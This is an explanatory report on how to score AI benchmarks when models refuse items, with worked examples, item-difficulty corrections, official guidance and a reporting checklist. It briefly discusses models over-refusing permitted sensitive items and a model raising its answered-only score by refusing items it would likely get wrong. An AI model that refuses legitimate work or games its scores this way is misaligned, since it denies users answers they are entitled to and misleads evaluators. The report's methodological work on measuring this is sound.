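When many models take the same test, their results show which items are hard. Qu and colleagues use a standard statistical model in which the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(aθ + b)).

Here θ is the AI model's ability, b is how easy the item is, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The calculation fits these values to the available answers and skips the missing ones. It can then predict how a model would have done on an item it refused, as long as other models answered that item.

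Model B answered every item, including those that Model A refused. It correctly answered 28 of the 40 sensitive items that Model A answered (70 per cent) and 30 of the 60 that Model A refused (50 per cent). The refused items therefore look harder, and filling in Model A's missing scores by category ignored that difference.

To predict Model A's result on them, the evaluator needs to know how it compares with Model B. The formula above works in log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), which makes gaps comparable between easy and hard items. With a set to 1 for every item, the steps are:

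1. On ordinary items, Model A scores 80 per cent and Model B 78 per cent, a gap of 0.12 in log-odds.
2. On the refused items, Model B scores 50 per cent, which is 0 in log-odds.
3. Adding the gap gives 0.12, or 53 per cent, so Model A would get about 32 of the 60 right and score 77.6 per cent overall.

But on the sensitive items that both models answered, Model A scored 60 per cent and the other model scored 70. If the evaluator uses that gap (−0.44 in log-odds) instead, Model A's predicted score on the refused items falls to 39 per cent, and its overall score falls to 76.7 per cent.

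The two predictions differ because the standard model gives each AI model a single ability that applies to every item. Qu and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work. It is a serious limitation when AI models refuse items, because the refused items often belong to one subject, and an AI model can be good at reading images in general but poor at reading sexual ones. If most of the other AI models refuse the same items, there will also be too few answers to estimate how hard those items are.

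Scoring refusals as wrong answers before fitting such a model would make things worse, because sensitive items that models declined would look difficult. The US standards agency NIST tested related statistical models on 22 commercial language models and three benchmarks. It found that they estimated uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods and gave useful estimates of item difficulty. The difficulty estimates are meaningful only if the answers recorded as wrong were actually wrong, rather than refusals.

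Each treatment amounts to a guess about how many of the 60 refused items Model A would have got right.

| Treatment of the refusals | Implied number right, of 60 | Model A's score |
|---|---|---|
| Count all as wrong | 0 | 74.4% |
| Assume guessing among four options | 15 | 75.9% |
| Item difficulty, gap from sensitive items | 23.5 | 76.7% |
| Weight by category and severity | 27.4 | 77.1% |
| Item difficulty, gap from ordinary items | 31.8 | 77.6% |
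| Fill in by category | 36 | 78.0% |
| Leave out | 47.5 | 79.1% |
| Count all as right | 60 | 80.4% |

The four statistical corrections give Model A scores within 1.3 points of one another, all above Model B's 76.0 per cent. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because none of them uses an answer from Model A to a refused item. If Model A cannot read explicit material at all, all four scores are too high.

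### How corrections have performed

Qu and colleagues tested item-difficulty models on simulated results, which let them check the estimates against the true abilities. In the missing-data tests, they simulated 1,000 models answering 1,000 items and repeated each set-up 50 times.

When the researchers removed answers at random, the estimates became less accurate as the share of missing answers rose towards 80 per cent. Their own method was about as accurate as most of its rivals and up to 50 times as fast. The results were similar in a second set-up, where answers were more likely to be missing for models and items later in their lists. However, the researchers had assigned abilities and difficulties without regard to position, so this set-up removed more answers from some models and items, but not from weak models or hard items in particular.

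The third set-up removed every wrong answer to some items. The method still ranked models and items well and recovered the underlying scores accurately, while an established program called mirt produced no result.

Success in the third set-up does not mean that the method can correct for safety refusals. The items the researchers had not selected kept all their answers, and each invented model had a single ability across all items, so performance on the complete items reliably predicted performance on the rest. Model A's performance on ordinary items might not reliably predict its performance on sensitive ones. A better test would give some invented models a separate, lower ability on one subject and make them refuse mainly items on that subject.

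*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) took a simpler approach with real models, repeating its analysis with the missing choices filled in. It gave 20 models short scenarios with two defensible options and recorded how often each model chose the more secular or more emancipative one. Most models received each scenario 30 times. In English, 2,658 of 148,500 replies (1.79 per cent) contained no usable choice. Only 51 of these were explicit refusals, and most of the others were blank or unreadable.

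The main analysis excluded these replies. The researchers then repeated it, replacing each missing reply with the option the model had chosen most often for that scenario. They recalculated Kendall's W, which measures how well several rankings agree on a scale from 0 to 1. They had used it to check whether the models stayed in the same order when the scenario's theme, the model's role, the language or the sampling temperature (how much randomness goes into a reply) changed. No value changed by more than 0.0051.

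This is good evidence that occasional failures did not affect the rankings, but much weaker evidence about refusals, because the repeat filled in only 1,518 of the 2,658 gaps. The other 1,140 exactly match 38 cases in which a model gave no usable answer to a scenario in any of its 30 runs, so there was no usual answer to copy. The gaps that the researchers did fill were easy to fill, since the typical model gave the same answer to a scenario about 99.5 per cent of the time.

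The unanswered scenarios could affect the ranks of individual models. YandexGPT, YandexGPT-Lite and Alice AI LLM each had no usable answer for 11 of the 225 scenarios, so the worst-case lower and upper bounds on each model's overall score would be 11/225, or about 5 points, apart. The 20 models' scores range from 0.551 to 0.839, an average of 1.5 points between neighbours, so the missing answers could move one of these models by about three places. Didenko and colleagues advise readers not to interpret small differences in the middle of the ranking.

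Their scenarios also have no correct answers, so it would make no sense to score a refusal as wrong or to count it as a vote for one of the two options. Didenko and colleagues point out that refusals partly reflect regulation and safety policy, which differ between countries, so they are not evidence of a model's values.

### Which score answers which question

Evaluators often use one score to answer every question about a model. NIST's *New Report*, an announcement of its guide to statistical models for benchmarks, lists problems with common ways of reporting results, including confusion between different notions of performance. When models refuse, evaluators can easily confuse at least three questions: what users receive, what the model can do, and which of two models is better.

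Scoring refusals as wrong measures what a model provides to a user who needs an answer to every item, because to that user a refusal is worth no more than a wrong answer. It also gives a model no credit for skipping hard questions, which is one reason Xun and colleagues used it for medical exams. But the score depends heavily on how many sensitive items the test contains. Model A correctly answers 80 per cent of ordinary items and 24 per cent of sensitive ones, while Model B correctly answers 78 per cent and 58 per cent.

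| Share of sensitive items in the user's work | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.4% | 77.8% |
| 10%, as in the test | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| 50% | 52.0% | 68.0% |

Model A is better for someone who seldom handles sensitive material but much worse for, say, a clinic that treats sexually transmitted infections. An overall score is useful only to someone whose work has roughly the same mix of sensitive and other material as the test. The rule also counts every refusal as a failure, even when the request was harmful and the model was right to refuse. An evaluator who wants to know how well a product serves its users should report over-refusals separately from correct refusals.

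The answered-only score suits a different kind of user, one who passes refused items to a person or another model. That user mainly needs to know how far to trust the answers the model gives, and for Model A the right figure is 79.1 per cent. The score is also attractive as a measure of ability because it counts only answers the model gave. However, a model could raise it by refusing more of the items it is likely to get wrong. If Model A had refused all 100 sensitive items, its answered-only score would have risen to 80.0 per cent.

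For ability, the bounds are the most defensible result because they require no assumptions about the missing answers. Their width correctly reflects how little evaluators learned from the test. The usual objection is that the bounds are too wide to be useful and that their ends describe models nobody expects to see, and a range of 24 to 84 per cent is indeed not much help. An evaluator can add a corrected estimate, such as 78.0 per cent, if the report states the assumption behind it. Without the bounds, readers may mistake the estimate for a measurement.

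The purpose of an evaluation also determines which end of the range matters more. A hospital choosing a model to read scans would want to know the lowest plausible score. Someone assessing whether a model could help with a dangerous task should worry about the highest, because the model might not always refuse. Scoring refusals as wrong answers would then make the model look safer than it is.

To compare two models' abilities, an evaluator can score them only on the items that both answered. Models A and B both answered 940 items, of which Model A got 744 right (79.1 per cent) and Model B 730 (77.7 per cent). This is fairer than comparing 79.1 with 76.0, since both models are scored on the same items, and it reduces Model A's lead from 3.1 points to 1.5. But it excludes the 60 items that Model A refused, so the result may not apply to them.

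Comparing models only on the items they all answered becomes less useful as more models are added. If five models each refused a different random 60 of the 100 sensitive items, only about one of those items would have answers from all five, and the ranking would be based almost entirely on ordinary material. In a large comparison, it is better to show the common-item result beside each model's bounds. It is also better to report how often each model refused separately from how well it answered, as Kashif and colleagues recommend for bias audits.

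### Testing a version with fewer safeguards

Evaluators can replace assumptions about the refused items with evidence only by getting answers to them. A company can allow this by giving approved evaluators access to a version of the model with its filters turned off or with less training to refuse. The evaluators then send the same items to both versions and compare the results item by item.

Suppose such a version of Model A answers 45 of the 60 refused items and gets 27 of them right. The bounds on Model A's ability become

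(744 + 27) / 1,000 = 77.1% and (744 + 27 + 15) / 1,000 = 78.6%.

Model A now comes out ahead of Model B's 76.0 per cent whatever it would have done on the last 15 items.

This conclusion assumes that the two versions have the same ability. To check this, the evaluator can score the other version on the 940 items that the public version answered. It should also get about 744 right. The check matters more when the versions differ in training than when they differ only in a filter, which leaves the model unchanged. Training a model to refuse can have side effects, such as the Brazilian model's weaker grasp of formatting instructions. Even if the versions match on ordinary items, they may differ on sensitive ones.

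Authorised access has other limits. The company decides who gets it, which safeguards to remove and often what the evaluator may publish, so independent researchers may be unable to repeat the test. The access may not cover the material being tested, since a company that relaxes its rules for cybersecurity researchers may not extend that exception to rating sex scenes. The results also describe a system that ordinary users can't reach, so evaluators should report them alongside the public version's refusal rate.

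To measure how many correct answers the safeguards hide, an evaluator has to give both versions the same sensitive questions with identical settings. The evaluator also has to turn off any fallback option, since another model might otherwise answer the blocked questions. The evaluator can then directly count the questions that the public version's safeguards stopped and the other version answered correctly. Headline scores can't replace this item-by-item test. If one version has a published score for coding and the other for safety, comparing the two scores doesn't reveal what the safeguards hide. Even a shared test reveals little if few of its items trigger the safeguards.

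### Official guidance and a medical precedent

Official guidance on benchmarks is new and mostly voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on draft practices known as AI 800-2. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's three stages as defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Refusals matter at each stage because the evaluator has to decide whether they are part of what the test measures, record them when they occur, and explain how they affected the score.

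NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the NIST draft and mentions refusals directly. NAAIMES is an international network of government AI evaluators from nine countries and the European Union. The document mainly covers capability evaluations and leaves out refusal testing and the interpretation of results.

The network advises evaluators to define exactly what they want to measure and to measure separately any components that could be confused, such as ability and willingness. It also distinguishes how a model produces its answers from how the evaluator scores them. Scoring should be the same for every model, but the prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to measure the best each model can do.

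NAAIMES says that in such a test, an evaluator may need to adjust prompts between runs to reduce refusals. It asks evaluators to record what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results. For Model A, this would mean reporting the original 60 refusals and the number that remained after each change. Otherwise a reader might mistake the final coverage for what ordinary users would get. If the evaluator adjusted the prompts for Model A but not Model B, the results could no longer show which model serves users better under the same instructions.

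Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem for longer. Diagnostic tests sometimes give no clear result, for example because a scan is blurred, and leaving those patients out of the analysis can make a test look better than it is.

The 2015 revision of STARD, a reporting checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, has separate items for how researchers handled indeterminate results and how they handled missing data. AI evaluators could make the same distinction. If a model looks at an image and replies that it cannot tell, the result is indeterminate, but if a filter blocks the image, the result is missing.

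STARD also recommends a diagram that follows participants through the study, so that readers can see where any dropped out. An evaluator could do the same for test items. Model A's diagram would show 1,000 items sent, 60 refused, all from the sensitive category, and 940 answers scored. A similar diagram for EmoNet-Voice would have shown whether the missing clips of gratitude reached GPT-4o Audio.

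### What to report

A report that includes the following would let readers apply whichever scoring rule fits their question:

- The number of items sent, and the number of non-answers from each cause: refusals, filter blocks, empty responses, unreadable output and unsupported labels. Abstentions need their own count.
- The same counts for each category of item and, where possible, each level of severity. Model A's overall refusal rate of 6 per cent hides a rate of 60 per cent on sensitive items.
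- How the evaluator detected refusals, with the error rate of that method against human labels on a sample of replies.
- The number of retries, the rule for when to retry, and the refusal count after the first try as well as the last.
- The full instructions and settings, including the output limit, any adjustable filters, any fallback model, and whether requests went through a website or an API.
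- The exact version of the model and the dates of the test, and the same details for any AI grader, along with the number of replies it failed to score.
- Coverage, the answered-only score and the refusal-as-wrong score, side by side. For Model A, these are 94.0, 79.1 and 74.4 per cent.
- Worst-case bounds for the whole test, for each category with gaps and for any difference between models that the report draws attention to.
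- For any corrected score, the method, the assumption it needs and the number of answers behind it. Model A's 78.0 per cent assumes that the refused items were no harder than the 40 sensitive items it answered.
- The result for each item, or at least its category and outcome if the material is too sensitive to publish.
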